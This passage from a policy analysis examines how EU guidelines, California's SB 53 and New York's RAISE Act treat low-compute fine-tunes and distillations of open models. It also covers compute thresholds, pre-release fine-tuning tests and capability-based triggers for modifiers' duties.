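| Rank-1 adapter, Qwen2.5-32B | 50 million | 6 trillion | 120,000 |
| Five passes through OpenThoughts3, Qwen2.5-7B | 60 billion | 6 trillion | 100 |
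| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 53 billion | 4.9 trillion | about 90 |

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from its own model, so the criterion would not have applied. But another company could have trained an open model in the same way and still been far from meeting the criterion. Counting the computation used to generate the attempts, as well as to learn from them, would lower the last figure only to about 70.

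Modifiers who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP instead, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if that model has systemic risk. The rank-1 run used less than 1/3,000 of the lower threshold.

The rules for counting compute leave out much of what goes into a distilled reasoner. For most models, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to changing the weights. For models with systemic risk, they must also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples they discarded. They don't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data or train a teacher model. If Qwen learned new reasoning steps from R1's traces, DeepSeek did most of the computation behind that ability, and none of it is included in the modifier's total.

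When developers calculate the cumulative compute of a merged model, they must include the training behind all the weights they combined. The guidelines don't explain how to apply this rule to the one-third criterion when someone adds a task vector to a model. The addition takes only a couple of operations per weight, but the training behind the vector may have been extensive, and a different company may have paid for it.

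The Commission made its threshold relative because training on a fixed amount of data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat modifiers of large and small models differently. It also argues that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such a large modification changes systemic risk, so the modifier should assess that change.

The second reason implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which is questionable if a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP can more than double a model's AIME score. Qwen2.5-32B is below the threshold at which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk, so neither Alibaba nor the modifier would have to assess such risks unless the Commission designated the model on other grounds. The original provider of an open model above the threshold would have to assess them, but the guidelines define the lifecycle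 it must monitor as development by the provider or on its behalf. Modifications by anyone else fall under the separate rules for modifiers.

Since the criterion is only indicative, the European Commission could in principle treat a low-compute modification with a large effect as a new model. Under its *General FAQ*, however, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. Even then, they usually have to document only the modification and its data. The full systemic-risk duties apply only if the original model was classed as posing systemic risk. According to the guidelines, few modifications currently meet the criterion, and the Commission may take a different approach later.

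The guidelines aren't legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026 and sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025, such as Qwen2.5, have until August 2027 to comply. In June, the European Parliament (2026) adopted an amending regulation that postponed rules for high-risk AI systems but didn't roll back obligations already in force, including those for general-purpose models.

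### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes compute used for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. By the formula above, Qwen2.5-32B's training compute is about 1/28 of the threshold.

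The act's duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. Someone who uses 10¹⁹ FLOP to fine-tune another company's frontier model doesn't seem to qualify, even though the modified model's total compute across all stages would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Only frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

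Under the act, a large developer that assesses its open model honestly would have to consider what others could do after modifying it, though the act doesn't prescribe fine-tuning tests. The act defines deployment as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing the weights. Catastrophic risk includes any foreseeable and material risk that deployment will contribute to a disaster, such as one involving a biological weapon.

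The legislature also noted that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it, and all three considerations favour a definition based on compute.

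Under the version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. This rule fits how open reasoning models are made more closely, because it depends on where the training data came from. But a run costing a few hundred dollars would use less than a ten-thousandth of that amount. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

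The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* compared the two states' standards while New York's was still a bill. The bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which is narrower than California's standard of foreseeable and material risk. The difference matters for open models because a developer can easily foresee that somebody will fine-tune its model for a harmful purpose, but a particular disaster is seldom a probable result.

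SB 1047, an earlier California bill, tried to assign responsibility for fine-tuned models more directly. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version in which a new state division would set the compute threshold for fine-tuned models from 2027. Under the final version, a fine-tune of a covered model would have counted as a separate covered model if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Below either threshold, the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care that modified versions wouldn't cause serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

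The 3 × 10²⁵ threshold is about three million times the compute used in the rank-1 run, so almost no one modifying a model would have reached it. But SB 1047 would have left a smaller gap than the rules that followed, because it made someone responsible for every modified version of a covered model. Critics objected that this made developers responsible for what strangers did with their models, and that open releases would become too risky.

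### Could the original developer have found the ability?

The elicitation hypothesis supports putting more of the duty on the original developer. If a small update only brings out an ability the model already has, the developer released that ability with the weights, knowingly or not. It could have discovered this by fine-tuning the model before release. This test takes little compute compared with pretraining, and one developer can run it for thousands of later modifiers. Hofstätter and colleagues' experiments with hidden abilities also showed that prompting alone can miss abilities that fine-tuning reveals.

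If the update teaches the ability, the modifier has a larger share of the responsibility, because the modifier chose the data and the original developer may have had no way to know what they contained. The clearest case is when a modifier trains a model on a dangerous subject that the original developer had filtered out of the pretraining data.

Both arguments make the answer depend on what the original developer could reasonably have known. Elicitation is only a rough guide to that, because an ability can be in a model from the start and still be very hard for its developer to discover in time. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so nobody could have fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on R1's traces when it came out. Alibaba could have tried reinforcement learning, and perhaps found the same ability that way, but few people outside the leading companies knew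 how well this would work.

Conversely, teaching can be easy to foresee. If a public dataset on a subject exists, the developer can expect people to train on it and can run that training before release. The same goes for Qu's composition-limited models, since the test takes the same work whether or not fine-tuning them counts as elicitation.

OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the models to estimate how capable a skilled, well-funded group could make them in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned versions performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" level of risk. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. OpenAI relied on these results in deciding to release the models.

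Such a test doesn't need to distinguish elicitation from teaching, since it measures what a modifier can achieve by any method the testers try. But its result holds only for the data and methods available at the time, while the weights stay public indefinitely. The developer also chooses which subjects to test, how hard to try and what counts as an acceptable result.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) considered whether a developer could calculate, before release, a limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's research centre, they wrote that they knew of no technique for this and were sceptical that one would appear soon. If they are right, the original provider can't reliably foresee the effects of small modifications, contrary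 to what the Commission's reasoning implies. Developers could then do little better than test individual cases, which can show that a model failed to acquire an ability in those attempts, but not that every cheap modification would fail.

Developers of open models also have fewer ways to respond to a bad result. A company that serves a closed model can add safeguards or withdraw it. Neither is possible once someone has downloaded open weights, so the developer would have to act before release by retraining the model, filtering its data or cancelling the release. Refusals built into the original model may not survive fine-tuning, because it can weaken safety training.

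### Triggers based on capability

If cheap modifications can have large effects, an obvious alternative is to base the modifier's duties on how much the model changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to measure this. One gives both models a level for each of several broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences:

d = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + … + |oₙ − aₙ|

The o's are the original model's levels and the a's are the altered model's. If the original has levels 3, 3, 2 and 4 and the altered model has 3, 4, 2 and 5, the distance is 2. Regulators would treat the altered model as new if the distance passed a threshold, which the study leaves them to set.

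The other method compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions, correcting for the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose that both models answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were otherwise independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so their expected agreement would be 65.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.71. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just the option it picks.

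These methods can give different results. Two models with the same overall level may get different questions right, and one model may give the same answers as another on easy questions but do much better on hard ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer comparing broad abilities, since general-purpose models are supposed to do many things. They acknowledge that this would miss a model that improved at only a few specific tasks. This is a serious weakness for safety, because an adapter that gave a model one dangerous skill might hardly change its general profile. Testing individual answers in the relevant subject would be more sensitive to such a change.

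The second method also has a problem specific to reasoning models. If the test measures the probabilities of options A to D before the model has written anything, it skips the chain of thought, where most of the improvement from reasoning fine-tuning occurs. Two models could look nearly identical on such a test but differ greatly after 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Comparing only their final answers would fix this but discard the probabilities.

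Every capability trigger also needs a baseline for the original model, and the choice of baseline partly determines who is responsible. Ward and colleagues' adapter raised the starting model's AIME score from 23% to 50%. Measured against the 23%, that is a large change, and the modifier would be responsible for it. But if the original developer had published the best score it could reach with a cheap fine-tune, and that was also about 50%, the adapter would have added nothing new, and the ability would have been part of what the developer released. Under a rule that used this second baseline, modifiers would be responsible only for what went beyond the developer's own attempts. Developers would also have a reason to search thoroughly for hidden abilities, since they would assess any they reported, while any they missed might later surprise everyone. However, if reporting an ability brought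 extra duties, developers might be tempted not to look.

The main argument for compute is that a modifier can estimate it before training starts, with one multiplication. The Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable one available, and wants conditions that are simple to check because so many people must check them. Compute has measurement problems too. *Training compute thresholds*, a companion to Pacchiardi and colleagues' study, discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and to verify it. But a modifier whose compute is 120,000 times below the threshold doesn't need a precise estimate.

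Testing a small fine-tune's capabilities can cost more than training it. For the nine-dollar adapter, testing every checkpoint on ordinary benchmarks cost nearly three times as much as the training. Evaluations for biological or cyber risk need specialists, and a hobbyist or university group couldn't realistically run them for every adapter. A rule that required such evaluations would probably stop many harmless projects, and people who intended harm would ignore it.

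Other measures of size would be worse than compute. The share of weights that changed can depend on the number format the developer stored them in. A limit on the number of trained parameters would be easy to apply, but it would exempt rank-1 adapters.

A narrower trigger for testing could exempt most small developers. The original developer would run fine-tuning tests on a short list of dangerous subjects, with the effort required depending on the model's size and the developer's resources. Modifiers would have to test only if they trained on material from those subjects or aimed to improve performance in them. This would concentrate testing where it is most useful, and a person adapting a model to solve school mathematics problems would not have to test at all. However, it relies on modifiers to describe their data truthfully, and it would miss abilities that improve as a side effect of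 training on something else. General reasoning is a plausible example, since a model that learns from mathematics to check its work and try again may do the same in chemistry.
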